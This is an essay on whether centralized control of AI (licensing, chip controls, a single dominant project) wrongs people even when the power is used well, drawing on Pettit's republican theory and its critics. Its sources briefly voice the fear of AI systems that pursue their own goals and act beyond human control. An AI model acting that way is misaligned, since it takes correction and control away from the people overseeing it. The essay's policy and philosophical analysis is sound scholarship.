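# The republican objection to centralized control of AI: is unchecked power wrong even when it is used well?

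## What is centralized AI control, and what is the republican objection to it?

Centralized control of AI is any arrangement in which one body, or a few bodies acting together, decides who may build or release the most capable AI systems. In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly advocated licenses for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of the objections to such plans are forecasts that officials will abuse the power, large companies will capture the regulator, or useful research will slow down, so each objection fails if its forecast is wrong.

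The republican objection is that unchecked power over other people is wrong in itself, so even a wise and fair controller of AI would wrong the people under its control. "Republican" here refers to a tradition of political thought, not the American party. The tradition includes Machiavelli, James Harrington and James Madison, and its modern revival owes most to the philosopher Philip Pettit.

### Licenses, chips and single projects

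AI licensing requires developers to get official permission before they train or release a powerful AI model. One current example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause other advanced development, and create a cabinet-level agency to write the rules that would end the pause. Once the pause ended, a company would have to submit its plans to the agency before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely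 to pass in a Republican Congress. After the Democrats' victory in November, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described it as gaining momentum, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. The federal government already does something similar informally. In 2026 OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

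Compute control means governing AI by restricting or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for governing compute rather than data or algorithms. A large training run needs a building full of machines that draw a great deal of power, so inspectors can detect it. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips. The number of arithmetic operations in a run is also a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

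Mild versions of centralized control are already law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers are negotiating into the annual defense bill. The act would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

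A much stricter version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned its training. The treaty would also ban keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would govern the agreement.

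A single dominant AI project is one organization, whether public, private, or mixed, that builds the most capable AI while everyone else stays out or falls behind. Proposals for such a project are less detailed. Ansari reports one by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI (the most capable AI at a given time), and Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as an alternative to their own plan. A dominant project could also emerge without a plan. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe how one laboratory or country might gain a self-reinforcing lead, either slowly or suddenly if AI begins to improve AI.

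A single proposal can combine the three forms. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid the release of any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer takes part in a federal testing program. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to recommend licensing requirements, outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware, and develop options for government oversight that include "potential nationalization".

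### Why people propose it

Advocates of these plans worry about misuse, loss of control and racing. They fear that someone will misuse a capable model to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. They also fear that developers will lose control by building systems that pursue goals of their own and that nobody can stop. Sanders told Cappelletti that a superintelligent system "could act independently of human control". Scher and colleagues think loss of control is the gravest danger. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments routinely guard against far smaller risks.

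Advocates want a central authority, rather than trusting developers to be careful, because the developers are racing each other. A company that fears the technology may still press on because a rival will continue if it stops. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On this reasoning, only a body that can bind every serious competitor can slow any of them down.

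Scher and his co-authors concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course. They may be right. Their claim only compares likely results, though, so a republican can accept it and still object.

### Two ideas of freedom

If freedom is non-interference, you are free to the extent that nobody actually obstructs or coerces you. If freedom is non-domination, you are free to the extent that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it.

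On the second view, the republican one, a person is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", a formula of Pettit's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry. Power is arbitrary in this sense, or unchecked, when the people subject to it do not control it, or when no effective rules constrain it. It need not be random or unreasonable. Domination is the condition of being subject to such power, and the standard example is the slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Republicans hold that companies and other people can dominate, as well as the state, so an AI company can dominate people just as a licensing agency can.

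Much current writing on AI and power focuses on the harm done when power is used. Stead and Hobbs divide the danger they call extreme AI-driven power concentration into three stages: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. They write that someone has to exercise AI-derived power for it to cause harm. A republican would object earlier, saying that people have already lost something at the first stage. The two positions are compatible, since Stead and Hobbs set out to define an extreme risk and offer no theory of freedom.

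### The argument

Put as a series of steps, the republican objection to centralized AI control runs as follows.

1. Unchecked power over people's basic liberties wrongs them, even if whoever holds it uses it well.
2. Centralized control of AI creates unchecked power over people's basic liberties.
3. So centralized control of AI wrongs people, even if its results are good.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is a moral claim that goes a little further than Pettit's definition of when a person is unfree. It adds that whoever creates or holds the power thereby wrongs that person. Somebody could accept the republican account of freedom and still regard some unfreedom as a misfortune, or as a fair trade for something else.

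Premise 2 is about institutions, and it could be true of one scheme and false of another, depending largely on whether the power is unchecked. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by Wilkins's account, the head of the new department would have total authority to define which AI counts as "advanced". Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after both houses of the U.S. Congress had passed a resolution approving it and the resolution had become law. In September 2026, senators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An official who must answer to a legislature or a judge may have a lot of power, but it is not obviously the kind that republicans condemn.

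The term "basic liberties" also poses a problem for the objection. It refers to choices that are important to a flourishing life and that everyone in a society can enjoy at once, such as speech, association and movement. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is hardly one of them, because only a handful of organizations could ever do it. An agency therefore does not dominate the public merely because it can forbid those organizations to train such a model.

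The objection therefore has to show how power over AI developers becomes power over everyone else, which could happen in at least two ways. One is through restrictions on research. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict certain machine-learning research as well as chips, partly because better algorithms could undo a limit on computing power. Inspectors would verify compliance by interviewing people, among other means. Almost any list of basic liberties includes the freedom to inquire and publish.

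The other route is through dependence. If people come to learn, write and organize with the help of a few AI systems, then whoever decides which systems exist and how they behave has power over speech and association too. Stead and Hobbs describe a version of this, in which someone who controls the information people get through AI can shape what whole populations know and believe. Dependence is a greater worry with a single dominant project than with a cap on new training runs, because the owner of the only capable system could change it for everybody overnight. Under Scher's treaty, people could keep using the AI they already have.

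### How independent of outcomes is it?

An objection to an arrangement is outcome-independent if it still has force when the arrangement produces good results. That can mean three different things, and people who use the republican argument do not always say which one they mean.

The weakest claim is that the wrong does not depend on how the power is used. This use-independent claim is part of premise 1.

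A stronger claim is that the wrong does not depend on how likely misuse is. Pettit and most of his followers accept something close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a master so benevolent that his slaves can safely expect to be left alone. Republicans say the slaves have "a master nonetheless", and that helping them requires reducing his power rather than improving his character further. Critics reply that domination is just a risk of interference, so only the likelihood matters.

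The strongest claim, which we can call the absolute claim, is that no benefit, however large, could justify imposing this wrong. The numbered argument does not support it. If a policy wrongs people, that is a reason against the policy, but other reasons may be weightier. Many republicans treat non-domination as a matter of degree and weigh it against other things. Most would not want to live in a society that regulated every detail of life, even under perfectly non-arbitrary rules, which suggests that they also care about non-interference itself.

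A person can hold the use-independent claim and reject the other two. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still wronged the other people on the road, but how badly he wronged them surely depends on how drunk he was. Someone who thinks of an AI licensing agency in this way will object to it even while it behaves well, but will object less as misuse becomes less likely. A person can also hold the first two claims without the third. They would think the agency makes people less free however trustworthy its staff are, but might still support it if the alternative is a 10% chance of extinction.

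Whether good results could change a critic's mind depends on which claim the critic is making. Suppose the Sanders–Casar department were created and ran for ten years with a spotless record, making prompt decisions, doing no favors for the president's friends, and avoiding catastrophe. A critic who holds only the use-independent claim should concede a good deal, since ten clean years are evidence that misuse is unlikely. A critic who holds the likelihood-independent claim would say that people were no freer under this department than under a corrupt one with the same powers, but could still vote to keep it because of what the public got in return. Only a critic who holds the absolute claim could ignore the record.

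All of these critics would also care about evidence that the department's power was checked, which has little to do with whether its results were good. Suppose a court had struck down one of the department's refusals in the fourth year, and the department had complied. That would be a reason to doubt that its power was unchecked, and if its power was checked, premise 2 is false.

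## Why would a benevolent ruler still make people unfree?

Republicans usually defend their idea of freedom with cases in which one side has complete power over the other but hardly uses it. Most people feel that something is wrong in these cases, but anyone who thinks of freedom as non-interference has trouble explaining what is wrong.

### The master and the colony

The law would let the kind slave master whip his slaves on a whim, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and more than a cruel master's slaves have. Republicans agree that the kind master's slaves are better off, but deny that they are freer, because both masters have the same power. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, made a similar complaint in 1855 when he wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

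Suppose a slave learns his master's moods. He finds out when to keep out of sight and which flattery works, so the master interferes with him less and less. The master could still do anything to him, and the slave has spent years adapting himself to another man's wishes. But anyone who defines freedom as non-interference has to say that he is becoming freer.

Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, used this case against Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" set out the standard account of freedom as non-interference. Berlin had rejected the idea, which Pettit traces to Thomas Hobbes, that you are free so long as nothing stops you from doing what you want, because a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that every door must be open to a free person, including those they don't want to go through. Pettit replied that an open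 door is not enough if a doorkeeper can shut it at will. If it were enough, people could free themselves by charming the doorkeeper, and he thought it absurd that "by toadying and fawning and placating I can liberate myself".

The two cases are not quite alike, however, because a slave who wins his master over changes what the master is likely to do, while a prisoner who learns to like his cell doesn't change the cell. Berlin could insist that a door is open even if the slave had to win his master over to get it opened.

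The other standard case is a colony. An empire gives the colonists no political rights, but takes little interest in them and seldom interferes. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made the colonists less free, which many people find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley, the English scientist and political writer, thought the lightly governed American colonies were in a state of servitude. In his 1769 pamphlet *The Present State of Liberty in Great Britain and Her Colonies*, he argued that if the English could make the colonists pay one penny, they "may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

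A government of the colonists' own could also take their last penny, but republicans answer that the colonists would control that government, as they had never controlled the English one. Republicans can therefore accept a lot of interference, provided the people subject to it control it. By their reasoning, an AI agency that rejected many applications under rules the public controlled would take away less freedom than one that approved every application but could refuse anyone for any reason.

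These cases show that people can lack something important even when nobody interferes with them, but it takes a theory to call that thing freedom. Slavery is a risky example to build on because so much else is wrong with it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit is answering there, thinks the real complaint is about being someone's inferior. As for the colony, someone who thinks freedom is non-interference can say that the colonists gave up some freedom to gain self-government, which is good in its own right.

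Pettit took much of his account from Quentin Skinner, a historian who studied Machiavelli and other early writers on liberty. The Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relation between a slave and his *dominus*, or master, and they thought it made the slave unfree however kind the master was. The opposite of a slave was the *liber*, or free person, which meant a citizen. Cicero held that liberty was not liberty at all unless it was equal. Machiavelli took up this idea in Renaissance Italy, James Harrington and Algernon Sidney did so in seventeenth-century England, and the *Federalist Papers* did so in America. Harrington's ideal was an "empire of laws and not of men". These writers differed over what freedom was, most had only men in mind, and Pettit does not claim that any of them held his theory in full. Skinner points out that people who were not republicans used the same idea.

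### Interference and domination

Pettit's 2026 paper builds the theory up from a single choice. A choice is a set of options from which a person can take exactly one. Suppose you are deciding whether to criticize the government in public, praise it or keep quiet. Someone interferes with that choice if they knowingly do any of these things:

- remove an option, for example by locking you up or by keeping the subject off a meeting's agenda;
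- replace an option with a worse one, so that criticizing the government becomes criticizing it and paying a fine;
- misrepresent an option, by lying to you about it or by manipulating how you see it;
- credibly threaten to do one of the above.

Offering you money to keep quiet is not interference, as long as you can turn it down. As Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), a reward you can refuse adds an option and leaves the old ones as they were.

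Some philosophers count only the removal of an option as interference. Under Pettit's wider definition, a company could interfere with millions of people without forbidding them anything, by training its chatbot to mislead them. But Pettit does not treat sending a newspaper a letter and sending it an email as separate options if the writer does not care which they send. By that reasoning, banning one of several interchangeable AI systems takes no option away from the people who use them, though banning the only good one might.

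Another agent can dominate your choice without interfering in it, if they have the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will. Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but not liberty, since they can speak only as long as the employer is willing.

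Domination of a choice comes in degrees. The powerful person may have a little or a lot to lose by interfering. Their power may last for a minute, like a mugger's, or for a lifetime, and it may let them block an option completely or only make it harder to choose.

A person can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person could have interfered in their life at will learns that they were less free than they thought. But Pettit argues that the dominator must know, because an agent who is unaware of having the means to interfere does not yet have the power to interfere. It seems to follow that a company whose AI could sway an election would not dominate the voters until somebody at the company realized the AI could do this.

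According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans called private domination *dominium* and public domination *imperium*. Pettit is concerned with the individuals who are dominated, and he assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of what it does to the people in it. If an agency can refuse an AI company a license at will, the company therefore has a republican complaint only to the extent that actual people lose freedom.

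### From choices to persons

Pettit says that the domination of a choice may always be "pro tanto bad", meaning that it counts against an arrangement but can be outweighed. He thinks the domination of a person is "indubitably objectionable". The two differ in which choices are dominated.

A party host who can switch off any song you put on has unchecked power over your choice of music. That might be a minor flaw in the party, but you can still deal with the host as an equal, and you don't need a law to prevent it. If the same host could decide whether you may speak in public, change jobs or move to another town, you would have reason to be careful around them all the time, and you would have lost your standing as an equal. This is what Pettit means by the domination of a person, which happens when someone has unchecked power over your basic liberties.

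Pettit has another reason for distinguishing free persons from free choices. If a person's freedom were just the sum of their free choices, hardly any two people would be equally free, because domination varies in so many ways from one choice to the next. But the republican tradition regarded free persons as one another's equals. Pettit therefore treats being a free person as a status. People with very different lives can share it if their society's law and customs protect them in the same important choices. Not all republicans agree. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that, apart from its rhetorical appeal, talk of free persons is mostly less useful than talk of free choices. If that is right, it is harder to distinguish the domination people can live with from the domination they clearly should not have to.

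Pettit's basic liberties include speech, association, movement, thought, worship, owning and trading things, making contracts and changing jobs. A basic liberty has to pass two tests: everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time, and it must not lose its appeal when many people do. A freedom to drive on whichever side of the road you like fails because drivers would crash into one another. A freedom to address a meeting whenever you like also fails, because nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking. Rules of the road and rules of debate turn these into liberties everyone can use.

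A society only needs to list the most general liberties, because the rest follow from them. If you are free to communicate your thoughts, you are free to send any message that doesn't infringe other people's basic liberties. This freedom presumably covers writing a pamphlet with the help of an AI model. The list also depends on technology, and modern citizens need liberties that would have made no sense in ancient Rome. Access to AI could be added to the list if people came to need it to work or learn.

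Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how well a society must protect these liberties. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without the other person's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason rather than on how they feel, so a timid person who fears a harmless neighbor is still free, and a slave who defies his master is still a slave. The test also allows inequality. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided that the first has no power over the second. It does not require complete protection, because people can look each other in the eye even if they could inflict trivial penalties on each other.

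Suppose a newspaper's staff cannot work without one company's AI system, and the company can cut off any customer it likes. The editor softens a story about the company in case it cuts the paper off. The company might never have considered doing so, but the editor had good reason to defer, so the arrangement fails the test.

The test works less well for a ruler whose goodwill is perfectly secure. If the kind master would stay kind whatever his slaves did, they would have no obvious reason to fear or flatter him. Pettit has to say that the master's power is itself the reason, but that is what the test was supposed to help us see.

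### Why a kinder master is not the remedy

In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora is married to Torvald, who has power over her under the law and customs of the time. Pettit asks us to suppose that Torvald is entirely well-meaning and may even regret the power that the law gives him. Nora would still depend on his goodwill lasting. A change in the law of marriage would free her, but Torvald cannot free her by being nicer or by resolving never to use his power, since he could change his mind.

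For centuries, writers of advice books for princes tried to make rulers virtuous. Republicans instead want to reduce the ruler's domination of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to do this, which are to cut back the unchecked power or to make people less dependent on whoever has it. In the case of AI, a court that could overturn an agency's refusals would check the agency's power, and rival AI systems that people could easily switch to would make them less dependent on any one provider. A company's promise to use its lead for the good of humanity does neither unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

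In *Republicanism* (1997), his first full-length statement of the theory, Pettit held that people enjoy non-domination as soon as institutions that block unchecked interference are in place. In the 2026 paper he compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease by being in the blood, whether or not the person knows about them. He also allows that laws need not provide all the protection, because social norms or the prospect of ostracism are sometimes plainly enough to stop the rich from using a power they have.

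This concession raises the question of why the master's own conscience can't count as protection if fear of ostracism can. The best answer seems to be that other people impose ostracism, so it would still restrain the master if he turned cruel, when his conscience no longer would.

Laws need a state to enforce them, and a state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that the state can avoid dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. This solution relies on citizens' power over officials, not on the officials' good character.

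The 2009 lecture puts the point in terms of probabilities. Berlin would be satisfied if the chance of interference were low for every option. Pettit wants it to be low even if the powerful person turns hostile. A master who never interferes while he is friendly may therefore meet Berlin's standard but fail Pettit's.

| | Chance that he turns hostile | Chance that he interferes if hostile | Overall chance of interference |
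|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| After his character improves | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| After the law limits his power | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |

Both reforms cut the overall risk of interference by the same amount. Only the change in the law reduces what the master could do to his slaves if he wanted to, so a republican will say that only this change makes them freer. Someone who cares only about the risk of interference has no reason to prefer one reform to the other.

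## Is domination anything more than a risk of interference?

Some philosophers would say that both reforms in the table above make the slave equally free, because domination is just a risk of interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this suggestion to William Paley, an English clergyman writing in 1785, and lists Robert Goodin, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Lars Moen among its recent supporters. If they are right, an unchecked AI licensing office is bad only to the extent that it is likely to abuse its power, and a good enough record would remove the objection to it.

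### The reduction to probability

Pettit argued against Berlin that a slave cannot free himself by flattering his master. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, answers with an example of Kramer's. Barry, a bully, stops Ernest from eating an apple now, but will let him eat it later if Ernest fawns over him until then. Ernest is no freer when he finally gets the apple, because all along he could eat it later if he fawned first, but could never eat it without fawning.

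Carter and Kramer hold that whether you are free to do a single thing depends on whether anyone prevents you, while your overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions are open to you and how likely it is that somebody will block each one. A mugger who demands your money or your life takes away a combination, because you can keep either but not both. A master takes away many more, because there are many things his slave can do only if he also keeps the master happy.

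Suppose a kind master has a 1% chance each year of seriously interfering with his slave, and a resident of a lawful neighborhood has a 5% chance each year of suffering an equally serious crime. Over twenty years, the slave has about an 18% chance of at least one such incident and the resident about a 64% chance. If we measured freedom by these figures alone, the slave would be much freer.

Carter and Kramer do not have to accept that. The 1% may hold only while the slave works hard and stays put. If he tried to leave, the master might drag him back nine times out of ten, so he would have little chance of living any life that includes leaving. The resident's 5% stays the same whether she leaves town or tells her neighbors what she thinks of them. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with republicans that the resident is freer.

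To separate the two theories, we have to suppose that the chance is 1% whatever the slave does, even if he walks away or campaigns against slavery. Then Carter and Kramer must say that he is freer than the resident, at least as far as these dangers go. Republicans must say that he is unfree, since the law still lets his master bring him back. The republican answer is harder to be sure of in this version, because the slave can now do nearly everything a free man can. But unlike the resident, he still needs a master's permission to live as he does.

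Republicans also have to explain why the resident is free when she is five times as likely to come to harm. By Moen's account, Pettit and Skinner ask the law only to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity, not to make interference impossible. Keith Dowding points out that criminals often escape punishment. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett describe a moderate republicanism that requires only common knowledge that the law generally punishes offenders. By that standard, the resident could be free with a 5% risk of crime if the police caught most criminals, but unfree with a 1% risk if they caught none.

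The point about combinations matters for AI. Suppose a licensing office has approved 99 of its last 100 applications. The rate may be that high because developers asked only for what they expected to get and kept quiet about the office's mistakes. Even someone who cares only about interference should want to know how the office would treat an applicant who had just criticized it in public.

Moen argues that the two ideas of freedom lead to the same institutions. Reliably enforced rights are the obvious way to make interference less likely, and they also let people look one another in the eye. Republicans could demand protection that depends even less on what powerful people happen to want, but Moen thinks this would require citizens to be so active in politics that the state would have to favor some ways of life over others. Cass (2025), in *Introduction*, sums up a later book of Moen's as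 a dilemma: republican freedom either gives us no new guidance or does not suit a modern society in which people live by different values. Cass thinks republicans can resist the first objection.

Republicans can at least point to cases where reducing domination and reducing the risk of interference favor different institutions. One licensing office might answer to nobody but have a director so trustworthy that the chance of abuse is 0.5% a year. Another might answer to a court, but with ordinary staff and slow court proceedings, so that its yearly chance of abuse is 1%. Someone who cares only about the risk of interference should choose the first office, and a republican should choose the second. In practice both might choose the second, because it is hard to be confident in the 0.5% estimate and the trustworthy director will eventually be replaced.

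Republicans do consider how likely interference is. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference. Pettit agrees that unchecked power should worry you more when its holder is more likely to use it, but he thinks that likelihood is not your only ground for complaint.

### Does everyone dominate everyone?

If unchecked power makes people unfree however unlikely anyone is to use it, a great many people may have that power over you. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, each too weak to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two are too kind to help. The slave depends on the kindness of those two, so republicans should say that they dominate him. Now suppose the hostile master becomes kind too.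 The slave still depends on his masters' kindness and still has reason to flatter them. Republicans say that a single master's kindness cannot make his slave free, and Simpson sees no reason to treat the kindness of three masters differently.

His real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. Mobs have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose that everyone in the village comes to reject caste, and he now draws water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions protect him, and by republican standards that is not enough.

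But everyone is in a similar position. The customers in a café could join to throw you out, and a few neighbors could beat you up. Anyone who might protect you could also join with others against you. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible, even for kings and generals, and that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. Niko Kolodny raised the same objection in a 2023 book, which Pettit quotes. Kolodny asks what would happen if every other person and organization wanted to encroach on you, and thinks it plausible that they would succeed.

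Republicans cannot simply reply that a group has no power until it forms, because their own theory relies on the power of an unorganized group. In that theory, the final safeguard against domination by a government is that its citizens would resist, by revolution if necessary, though they usually have no standing organization for doing so. Simpson argues that if citizens have the power to resist before they organize, your neighbors likewise have the power to attack you.

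Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might form a group have power as a group only if they are in a position to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them want to, they cannot do it together unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a time and place to act. Sounding out a stranger about a mugging is risky, so in a healthy society they will probably never find out. A Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century is in a different position. Everyone there knows that if one of them tells the customer to leave, the rest will back that person up, so they dominate the customer even if nobody says a word.

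By the same reasoning, citizens can have power over their government without having it over one another. In a healthy democracy, everybody knows that a protest against an unconstitutional government would attract support, and that a call to persecute a random person would not. Pettit borrows Lovett's comparison to drivers, who can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but don't thereby gain a way to attack cyclists together.

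The reply works well for strangers but less well for small groups whose members know one another. If Simpson's three masters have dinner together every night, any two could agree on a plan whenever they wanted. Lovett and Pettit should then accept that the masters dominate the slave, however kind all three are. They grant that a slave may also have good reason to fear masters who cannot yet team up but could easily become able to. In that case, they say, he has reason to fear a power the masters will probably acquire, not one they already have. So two slaves might have equally good reason to be afraid, though only one was unfree. Carter or Kramer could fairly ask why that difference should matter to either slave.

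AI companies may be more like the three masters than like the people who live by the park. If three companies ran every capable AI system, their chief executives could easily agree to cut off a troublesome journalist's access. Dividing control of AI among a few organizations might therefore not end domination.

Unpopular minorities are another problem for the reply. Kolodny objects that if the people want to hurt someone, they need only stop restraining the government. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the government does not give people a plan to stop checking it. But people who don't care what happens to a minority need no plan to stop protecting it. Pettit would presumably say that the minority is in danger of domination but nobody dominates it yet.

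### Power that exists and power that might arise

Pettit makes this kind of reply by distinguishing what an agent can do from what an agent might become. An employer who can fire you for your politics has power over you now. If your employer cannot do this, but someone might buy the company and give its managers that power, nobody has it yet. Both possibilities should worry you to the extent that they are likely to lead to interference, but only power that already exists gives you a complaint that does not depend on that likelihood.

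The word "could" can describe either a power someone has now or an event that might happen. "The licensing office could refuse me for any reason" describes the office's present power. "The big AI companies could capture the licensing office" is a forecast, and a critic who makes it should be ready to say how likely capture is and to consider evidence that it is rare. A critic who says that the office already answers to nobody is describing the present, so a record free of abuse would not refute the charge.

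An office can dominate people without being powerful in general. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards hired by a local council, who have plans for rescuing swimmers. If they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the beachgoers.

It can be hard to tell whether a power already exists. Suppose AI developers can appeal to a court, but the minister in charge may suspend appeals whenever he likes. The minister has unchecked power now, even if he has never suspended an appeal. The worry that a future legislature might abolish appeals, however, is a forecast. An AI bill that has not passed gives nobody any power, but a critic can tell from its text what power it would give, without predicting how anyone would use it.

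Many fears about a single dominant AI project are forecasts. A laboratory does not dominate anyone just because it may one day get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. Until it has that power, republicans have to argue about probabilities like everyone else. Once it does, they can object however unlikely interference is, but by then it may be too late to do anything about it.

Pettit's distinction still leaves some strange results. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s, maintaining them as a hobby but never using them. In the example, Gaus knew nothing about the general. Gaus found it counterintuitive to say that he became freer when the general gave the missiles up. But the general's power was real, and the general knew he had it.

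Lovett's view, as reported in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, would not count the general as dominating anyone, because it limits domination to social relationships in which people take account of one another. The paper rejects that answer and accepts that the general made people less free, because no institution controlled his use of the missiles. This seems the more consistent position for republicans, who think that someone can dominate you without your knowing it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who secretly kept a copy of an AI model capable of shutting down hospitals would dominate the patients, even if the engineer meant no harm.

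### Is the real wrong inferiority?

Kolodny has a different explanation of what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short essay on his book of the same name, he says he thinks political philosophy needs more than a fair distribution of goods and the protection of natural rights. He adds a third kind of value, partly inspired by the republicans. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Pecking Order* (2024) describes this value as a claim against inferiority, meaning a lower place than others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard.

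The slave has this complaint because his master ranks above him, but the resident of the lawful neighborhood does not, since burglars are not her superiors, however many there are. Kolodny therefore doesn't need to compare their risks of interference, or adopt the republican definition of freedom, to explain why the slave seems to be in a worse position than the resident.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls concerns with domination "an unstable amalgam" of concerns with social hierarchy and with protection from invasion. He also describes hierarchies in which nobody dominates anybody. For example, if the law announced harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, but both punishments deterred equally well, white people would gain no power, but the law would still rank them higher. Kolodny also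 objects when some people simply have more power than others in the same group. An AI licensing system might have this fault if it reserved the best models for a favored few. The license holders might have no power over you, but they could have more influence than you over everyone else.

Goodwill matters more to Kolodny than it does to republicans. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that power makes one person another's superior only if the powerful person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it. Pettit infers that, on this view, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well-meaning, whatever the marriage law was, and that Kolodny's ideal therefore provides a much weaker case for changing the law. But this doesn't seem to follow. By Pettit's own account of Kolodny's view, a weaker person submits if they feel grateful to the stronger one for not using their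 power, and Nora might feel that gratitude even if Torvald were entirely well-meaning.

Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about organizations. Kolodny thinks that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, and that it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. On his view, an AI company or a licensing agency cannot make you its inferior, though the people who run it can make you theirs. Pettit counts organizations as agents, so he thinks the agency itself can dominate you. An AI system that ruled over people would not be a natural individual either, so Kolodny's view seems to imply that nobody could be its inferior, however much power it had.

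Kolodny thinks officials can have power over everyone else without being their superiors. To do so, they must use their power for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules as other citizens, and answer to those citizens, who should have equal influence over them. He leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary. Pettit finds it unclear whether a constitution has to impose these conditions or officials may simply choose to follow them. The answer matters for AI licensing. If officials may choose, an honorable director could remove the wrong by behaving well, and ten years of conscientious decisions would be evidence that there was no wrong. If the law must impose the conditions, Kolodny's demands are close to Pettit's in practice.

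An office in which no individual had much power would be a hard case for Kolodny. Suppose the government chose a hundred citizens by lot each month to vote on AI license applications, and nobody could appeal. None of these citizens would rank above anyone else for long, but the office could still refuse anyone for any reason. Republicans would object to it just as strongly. Kolodny might need a different complaint, such as that the office left people with worse choices than they were entitled to, and good results could answer that complaint.

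## Who has applied the argument to AI, and what did they conclude?

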